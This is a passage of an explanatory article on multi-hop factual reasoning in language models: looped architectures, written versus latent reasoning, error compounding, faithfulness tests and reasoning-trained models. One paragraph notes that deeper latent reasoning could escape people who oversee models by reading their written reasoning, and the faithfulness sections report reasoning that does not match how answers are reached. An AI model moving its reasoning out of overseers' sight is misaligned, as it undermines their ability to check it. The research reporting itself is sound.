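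Raschka calls looping a tiny change to the design and argues that a larger ordinary model would get the same effect, but experiments on small networks suggest this isn't true for combining facts. Kohli and colleagues' ordinary network had as many layers as the looped one ran in two passes, and twice the weights, but it never learned to combine facts that it hadn't combined during training. It is unknown whether this holds for frontier models, because their training text gives them far more varied practice.

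A modest increase in depth could explain the jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate, from open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would double the horizon about 2.6 times, from GPT-5.5's three minutes to about 19. But OpenAI compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not GPT-5.5's, and according to the post, repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

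Astra's scores on individual benchmarks are also inconclusive. It scored 56 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on causal reasoning and 37 points higher on a lookup task with up to ten hops, as one would expect if looping allowed more steps in a row. But it scored only 6 points higher on sudoku, which also takes many dependent steps, and 25 points higher on a set of hard science questions. The most direct test would be to train two versions of one model on the same data, with and without the loop, and compare them on the same chains. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

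The cause also matters to people who oversee models by reading their written reasoning. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of passes later. If it could, Pachocki's assurance about depth would be true only of the current setting.

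## Writing out the intermediate answer

Written reasoning lets an ordinary transformer send an intermediate result back to its early layers, as a looped transformer does. Written reasoning greatly improved results on SOCRATES, and it let Balesni and colleagues' models combine synthetic facts that they could not combine when answering immediately.

### One chain becomes several lookups

Greenblatt's question goes from Pushkin's age at death to a US state, and then to that state's flower. A model can write "37", recall and write "Nebraska" (the 37th state), and then recall goldenrod. Each lookup starts again from the first layer, so a chain of *k* hops needs no more layers than recalling a single fact, and the model doesn't need a second copy of its facts in later layers.

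The disadvantage is that the model has to commit to one answer. Its internal state can give some weight to both 37 and 38, but if the correct number is 37 and the model writes "38", the next lookup starts from the wrong number.

### How errors add up

With written reasoning, a chain can still fail at any lookup. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) writes the chance that every step succeeds as a product:

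P(all *k* steps right) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each *p* is the chance that a step is right if all the earlier steps were right. If errors are independent and every lookup is equally reliable, the chance that all *k* steps are right is *p*ᵏ.

| Accuracy per fact | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 53% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 83% |
| 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

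The last row uses Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's single facts. With written reasoning, the model answered 96.8% of his composed questions correctly, slightly below the predicted 99%, perhaps because a model can also misread a question or make a mistake when adding 1900 to a number.

As with latent chains, models score higher than the product of their per-fact accuracies when their errors cluster in the same questions. A model that knows every fact in half of the questions but only 80% of the facts in the other half gets 70% of four-hop questions right, compared with 66% if its errors were spread evenly across questions.

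According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models sometimes write a wrong step and correct it internally without mentioning the correction. This helps accuracy, but a reader sees a wrong intermediate answer followed by a right final answer.

More often, later steps build on the mistake. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of asking which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step names someone connected with the films instead of J. R. R. Tolkien, every later step can be consistent with that name and still lead to the wrong university. Models may also justify an early mistake with claims they would otherwise reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 as a factor, but when asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. Even when models were prompted to think step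 by step, 95% of their remaining wrong answers involved such false justifications.

The product already includes failures caused by a wrong first step. Writing does additional harm if the model would have answered correctly without it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked small models whether statements about historical events contained anachronisms. Written reasoning lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 78% to 67%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 75% to 87%.

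### Self-ask prompting

Press and colleagues' self-ask prompting makes the separate lookups explicit. The prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed format, which the model then follows for a new question. One of their questions asks who was president of the United States when superconductivity was discovered:

| What the model writes | Content |
|---|---|
| Whether it needs follow-up questions | Yes |
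| First follow-up question | When was superconductivity discovered? |
| Intermediate answer | 1911 |
| Second follow-up question | Who was president of the United States in 1911? |
| Intermediate answer | William Howard Taft |
| Final answer | William Howard Taft |

In plain written reasoning, the model may mix several facts in one sentence. Self-ask makes the model state each question before answering it. Self-ask's fixed labels also let a program stop the model after a follow-up question, send that question to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer.

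Press and colleagues found that writing out the steps narrowed GPT-3's gap on Compositional Celebrities. They also wrote a more varied test, Bamboogle, with two-hop questions that Google's search engine answered incorrectly. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that it has 125 questions. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on Bamboogle and two larger collections: 2WikiMultihopQA, which contains the birth-date comparisons described earlier, and MuSiQue, whose questions are made by joining single-fact questions.

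| Method | Bamboogle | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 17.6% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| Plain written reasoning | 46.4% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Self-ask | 57.6% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| Self-ask with a search engine | 60.0% | 40.1% | 15.2% |

Most of the improvement on Bamboogle came from writing any steps at all. Self-ask added another 11 points, or 14 questions, but had almost no lead on the other two collections. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the search engine helped far more than the format did, probably because GPT-3 lacked many of the facts.

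Su, Le and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects more clearly in *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought*, using Llama 2 70B. In their method, the model first turns the question into a chain with blanks, such as "Bahamas Securities Exchange, country, blank", then fills them in order. The scores count only exact matches with the expected answer.

| Method | Bamboogle | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
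| Immediate answer | about 23% | 33% | 14% |
| Blanks filled from memory | 42% | 46% | 24% |
| Blanks filled from retrieved text, then memory | 57% | 62% | 39% |

Writing out the chain raised the score even without retrieved text, and adding retrieved text raised it by about the same amount again. Using the same model, self-ask with Google search scored 49% on Bamboogle.

Current models don't need worked examples of follow-up questions; an instruction to think step by step is usually enough, and some models write out steps even when told not to. The self-ask format still works, but it has no consistent advantage. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) reran Press and colleagues' original prompts on MuSiQue with retrieved text, and compared them with a prompt that had the model lay out its reasoning as a database query. Self-ask scored lower than the query prompt with an 8-billion-parameter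 model (25.0 versus 28.8) but higher with a 70-billion-parameter one (46.8 versus 43.8).

### Four-hop questions in 2026

Detkov and colleagues' models composed at most 12% of four-hop chains from memory when they answered immediately. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written reasoning helps at that length, using 967 human-checked four-hop questions. In one, the model must name the political party in the country of *Candida*'s author that was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. It has to get from *Candida* to George Bernard Shaw to Ireland, calculate 35, and find the Irish party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. Every question includes a calculation and offers four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

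| Model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 56% |

The first column isn't a clean test of latent composition because Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently reasoned in writing even when told to return only a letter. It wrote 611 tokens on average, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4. Written reasoning also did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 63% to 55%.

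Gu and colleagues also asked each step separately and supplied the correct answers to the steps before it. These are GPT-5.4's results, with the product of the four steps added for comparison:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 86% | 87% | 85% | 66% | 42% | 49% |
| Written reasoning | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 66% | 71% |

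Lucky guesses can explain why the model did better on whole questions than the product predicts. With written reasoning, about 34% of chains should contain an error. If the model still picks the right option on a quarter of those questions, its expected score rises from 66% to about 75%.

Writing does more than supply the bridge, as the separate steps show. If GPT-5.4 wrote down each intermediate answer but reached it without reasoning, its expected score would be about 42%, or 56% counting lucky guesses. The rest of the improvement to 71% probably comes from reasoning within the steps, especially the last one, where accuracy rose from 66% to 80%. Some of that reasoning is arithmetic, but *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that writing also helps models recall single facts that need no calculation.

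Written reasoning helps little when the model lacks the facts. When models answered all four steps of a question correctly, their average accuracy on the full question was about 60% with immediate answers and about 82% with written reasoning. The compositionality gap therefore shrank from about 40% to 18%, although guessing makes both gaps look smaller than they are. When a model had missed three of the four steps, written reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points).

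The format of the answer affects these results too. Without multiple-choice options, GPT-5.4 gave the exact expected answer to 23% of the questions when answering immediately and 27% with written reasoning, while Qwen3-Max rose from 18% to 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 21% to 15%, but Gu and colleagues found that the automatic marking often missed its final answer in long prose.

Writing out the steps may not help when the prompt already contains the facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of six models on questions about database entries supplied in the prompt. Telling the models to think step by step and follow the connections one hop at a time lowered their scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, by 0.020 on two-hop questions, 0.043 on three-hop and 0.031 on four-hop. The losses are small. In this setting models can often combine facts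 without writing, so extra steps mainly add chances for error.

### Does the answer follow the written bridge?

A model may write the right bridge and then give an answer that was determined before it wrote the bridge. To test for this, researchers change the written bridge and check whether the answer changes to match. The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

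Researchers must delete the text after the mistake, because a model may simply copy a final answer left in it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct reasoning, mostly about arithmetic, that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so in 1%.

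Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by cutting the text after the changed step. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six invented facts in the prompt and had it write every intermediate entity. They replaced one of these entities with another that led to a different, known answer. The model gave that answer in 88% of cases, so it was evidently using the written entity.

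They also replaced the model's internal state at the written entity without changing the text. The answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they inserted the same state at a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model depends on its written steps. But they replaced the state only from layer 8 onward, so the original name remained in earlier layers, where later tokens could attend to it. Even when they applied the same method to the original fact in the prompt, it redirected the answer in only 83% of cases.

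The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps as the chains got longer. Replacing its internal state changed the answer as predicted in 68% of two-hop cases but only 30% of six-hop cases. For both models, the prompt supplied the facts and the names were invented, so neither model had a stored answer to use.

The results are different for real facts. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and two sets of arithmetic problems. They replaced one written step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. They also tried removing the step and everything after it. These are the typical falls for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

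| Change to the reasoning | StrategyQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One step replaced, then the model continues | 3–9% | 37–69% |
| The step and all later ones removed | 14–19% | 79–98% |

The first row alone would be weak evidence, because a model that continues writing can restate the missing fact. In the second row it cannot, and its answer still barely changes. For many of these factual questions, the answer apparently didn't depend much on the remaining steps. Using an irrelevant fact also tests only whether a step is necessary, not whether a different bridge would lead to a different answer.

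Cox and colleagues tested both with real facts. One of their tasks asks whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible, which requires knowing which sport the player plays and which sport the phrase belongs to. Before the model wrote anything, they used a simple formula to predict its final answer from its internal state. Given one question that the model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, the formula correctly distinguished them 81% to 96% of the time on the sports task and at least 99% of the time on a task about anachronisms. On logic puzzles, where writing generally helped more, the figure was only 69% to 88%.

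Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports task, where 52% changed. Written reasoning had also raised that model's accuracy on the task from 78% to 89%, so the model evidently needed the steps.

But when Cox and colleagues inserted false reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed reasoning for that task. Altering the bridge can therefore change the answer to match, even if the model had settled on an answer before writing the original bridge.

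The answer can also influence the bridge. When Cox and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards "yes" on a sports question, the model falsely wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer.

If the answer doesn't follow an altered bridge, the model may have detected the mistake. Replacing Nebraska with Ohio in the Pushkin chain contradicts a stored fact, and *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) finds that models often fall back on stored facts when a premise conflicts with them. A more informative test would alter the bridges in chains of real facts that a model can answer only with written reasoning. If the answers then followed the altered bridges, for example by changing from goldenrod to Ohio's carnation, the model would be unlikely to be repeating memorised or already settled answers.

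## Reasoning-trained models on questions that need many facts

When asked for the flower of the state whose number equals Pushkin's age at death, a reasoning-trained model usually splits the question into lookups and checks its results without being told to. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely. This strengthens what the model already produces occasionally, but it adds few facts. The reward only indicates whether an answer was right, and training can't reinforce a fact that never appears in an attempt.

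### What the training changes

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight ordinary chat models with their reasoning-trained counterparts. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 got 54% right when told to give only the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 got 78%. The researchers then told both models to work down the code system, from chapter to code range to procedure. V3's score rose to 72% and R1's to 79%, so V3 had apparently stored many of the facts it had seemed to lack.

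Released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the researchers also tested reinforcement learning separately. They collected facts that Qwen3-8B got wrong and used reinforcement learning to train it on those whose two names never appear together in public training text. They then tested it on other kinds of fact, whose names often appear together. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts. The training did not include the tested facts, so the model had probably stored them earlier and become better at recalling them, although it may also have become better at guessing.

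Most of the gain came from training on the model's own current attempts. Accuracy reached only 2.4% when the researchers collected right answers once and trained on those, but it reached 9.6% when they kept collecting new right answers from the model as it improved.

Imitating another model's reasoning helped less with the medical codes. A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's written reasoning got 38%, the same as the ordinary chat version, while a reasoning-trained version got 48%. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the imitating model's wrong answers. In about 80% of them, it wrote words such as "wait", as if correcting itself, but never changed its first guess. Imitation worked better on Gu and colleagues' four-hop questions, all of which include a calculation. With written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B got 60% right, and a version trained on R1's reasoning got 73%.

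Reasoning-trained models may still not recall facts as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two trivia collections by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points but did not help on mathematics.

### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact, which splitting up a question can't explain. *Thinking to Recall* (March 2026), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research, studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off, so both settings draw on the same stored facts. The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, about 90% of which need a single fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a certain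 book.

They sampled 100 answers per question and calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. This can reveal facts that a model has stored but seldom recalls. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both collections, and the gain often grew with *k*. On SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3 32B's score at high *k*. Reasoning did not help more on questions that need several steps than on simple ones, although there were few multi-step questions.

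*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reasoning-trained models' repeated answers to the same question were more consistently right with reasoning on. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that their higher pass@*k* comes from more varied guesses.

Gekhman and colleagues tested two possible causes in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was the extra computation the model gets from writing more text, whatever the text says. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had it answer again.

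| Condition, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Reasoning replaced with filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler seems to account for most of the gain on a single attempt, though the comparison is approximate because the last row leaves out a few questions. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the benefit did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

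The second possible cause was that writing down related facts helps the model recall the right one. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed those that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining list, either with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning. Both methods worked clearly better than filler text of similar length, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as full reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly with reasoning off but gave the right answer, Birendra, after seeing a list of the earlier kings.

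The list could still mention the right answer in another context, which might have given it away. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerable.

Better recall of single facts matters more in longer chains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. The models could not reliably answer questions about 26% to 34% of the facts with reasoning off, or 11% to 12% with it on. If errors were independent, a model that recalls 70% of facts would recall all four facts in 24% of four-hop questions, while one that recalls 88% would do so in 60%.

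### Reasoning on and off, by number of hops

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, using 480 three-hop and 166 six-hop questions in Chinese. The models could not search. The table shows accuracy with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | One hop | Three hops | Six hops |
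|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 46% → 45% | 41% → 47% | 22% → 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47% → 52% | 43% → 50% | 27% → 42% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 44% → 51% | 21% → 49% | 18% → 42% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 62% → 64% | 51% → 63% | 41% → 52% |

The average gain was 3 percentage points on one hop, 13 on three and 17 on six.

Models with reasoning off probably still wrote some steps. You et al. describe them as using short written reasoning, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which includes two of these models, reports that models keep reasoning when told not to. The table therefore probably compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The written steps may explain why the models' six-hop scores with reasoning off were so much higher than the 2% to 6% that Detkov et al. measured for latent composition.

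You et al. also tested the models on each step separately, with the correct answers to earlier steps filled in. Reasoning improved accuracy less on single steps than on whole questions, and they take this as a sign that it mainly helps models combine facts. But small gains on each step multiply. On the steps of six-hop questions, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose by 12%, from 60.5% to 67.7%. Compounded over six steps, that would raise accuracy on whole questions by 95%, and the actual rise was 85%. The same calculation gives a rise of 57% for Qwen3 32B, whose accuracy rose by 54%, and 24% for the largest model, whose accuracy rose by 25%. But on three-hop questions, all four models improved by more than their gains on single steps would predict, so getting better at combining facts probably contributed there.

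The calculation predicts relative gains much better than actual scores. With reasoning on, the largest model answered 77% of the individual steps of six-hop questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get 21% of the whole questions right, but it got 52%. Errors may cluster in certain questions, and some questions contain clues that make a hop easier or unnecessary. One example is a question about the year of death of the Russian scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Vladimir Putin was first elected president. The answer is 2019, when Zhores Alferov died. A model that can't reliably recall the election year can still narrow the choice to a handful of Russian laureates.

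Newer models also gained from written reasoning on Gu and colleagues' four-hop questions. GPT-5.1 rose from 39% to 72%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 62% to 77% and Gemini 3 Flash from 67% to 76%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 28 points to 5.

### Missing facts and failed combination

A model may miss a multi-hop question because it never stored a fact, can't recall one it stored, or fails to combine the facts. Reasoning helps much less with the first problem than with the other two. It narrowed the compositionality gap on Gu and colleagues' four-hop questions, and the table shows its effect on single facts.

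| Problem | What happens with reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not stored | Models answer 5–20% of the facts they had missed | *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Models answer 40–65% of the facts they had missed | *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* |

The first row probably includes some facts that the models inferred from others, and some that the test wrongly counted as not stored.

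Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for a similar difference across whole benchmarks. They divided 24 benchmarks into those that mainly require recall of facts and those that mainly require reasoning. When they prompted 16 models to reason in writing, scores on the reasoning benchmarks rose for 14 models. Scores on the recall benchmarks rose for only nine, and the overall change in those scores was not significant.

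This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' results, but many of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognise the right answer. Reasoning helps less if the difficulty was not in recalling facts. These averages also can't show whether a model missed a particular question because it lacked a fact or because it failed to combine the facts it had.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much models depend on seeing the right answer among the options. In science questions, they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell sharply, even with written reasoning. A model that scores well on a multiple-choice multi-hop test may therefore have chosen some answers that it could not have produced without seeing the options.

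### A wrong fact carried forward

Reasoning-trained models can still build on a plausible but wrong intermediate fact, as in *THOR*'s example of *The Hobbit*. A model might date Putin's first election to 1999, the year he became acting president. If the question did not say the scientist was Russian, the model could then pick Martinus Veltman, who shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics, and answer 2021, the year he died. Rereading this reasoning for contradictions won't reveal the mistake, but the model may notice it if the question includes another detail, such as the scientist's nationality.

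Gu and colleagues measured how much mistakes in earlier steps add to the error rate at later ones. When models answered immediately, they got the fourth step wrong about 28% of the time if they had the right answers to the earlier steps, and 33% of the time if they had to rely on their own answers. Most errors at the fourth step therefore came from the step itself, which was also the hardest. Written reasoning lowered the error rate at every step, but earlier mistakes still caused some errors at the fourth.

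Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning by running the same model with web search turned on. They compared reasoning in which every fact was correct with reasoning that contained at least one invented fact.

| Facts in the reasoning | Right final answer, SimpleQA-Verified | Right final answer, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one invented | 26.4% | 32.2% |

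Hard questions explain part of this difference, because they lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with invented facts were still right less often, but the difference was much smaller. This doesn't prove that the invented facts caused the wrong answers, because an attempt that starts from a bad guess may produce both.

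Choosing better reasoning could recover some of the lost accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions if the model answered only from reasoning that recalled facts and contained no invented ones. But the method requires several attempts and a fact-checker with web search, and a system with web search could often look up the answer directly.

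### What guessing rates measure

A model that admits it doesn't know an intermediate fact can stop before it builds on a guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests how often models decline to answer factual questions instead of guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model does not answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

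In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. On an earlier autumn leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Nor does the rate indicate how often a model's answers are wrong, as two invented models show:

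| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 670 | 300 |
| Wrong | 165 | 140 |
| Declined | 165 | 560 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 20% | 32% |

Model B guesses less often when it doesn't know, but an answer from Model A is more likely to be right.

The rate also covers only final answers. A model that declines when asked directly for a birthplace might still guess it partway through a chain of reasoning, where it needs the birthplace to continue. To measure this, researchers would need to check whether models stop, express doubt or invent a fact when they reach a hop they can't answer.

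### Results with search tools

A model with search tools can look up facts it has not stored, so its scores depend on its ability to search and read as well as to recall and combine facts. You et al. tested five systems with and without search on 50 three-hop and 50 six-hop questions. Search raised accuracy by about 9.5 percentage points on average. Kimi and Wenxin gained less than the others, partly because irrelevant search results led them to decline questions they could answer from memory.

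*Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) reports that reasoning before a search improved several methods that prompt a model to search, especially on multi-hop questions. But it did not help Search-R1, a method that trains the model to use search, and it lowered Search-R1's scores on several multi-hop tests. When the researchers trained Search-R1 with reasoning turned on, the model wrote much more but searched less often. The model may have relied on its memory for facts it could have looked up.
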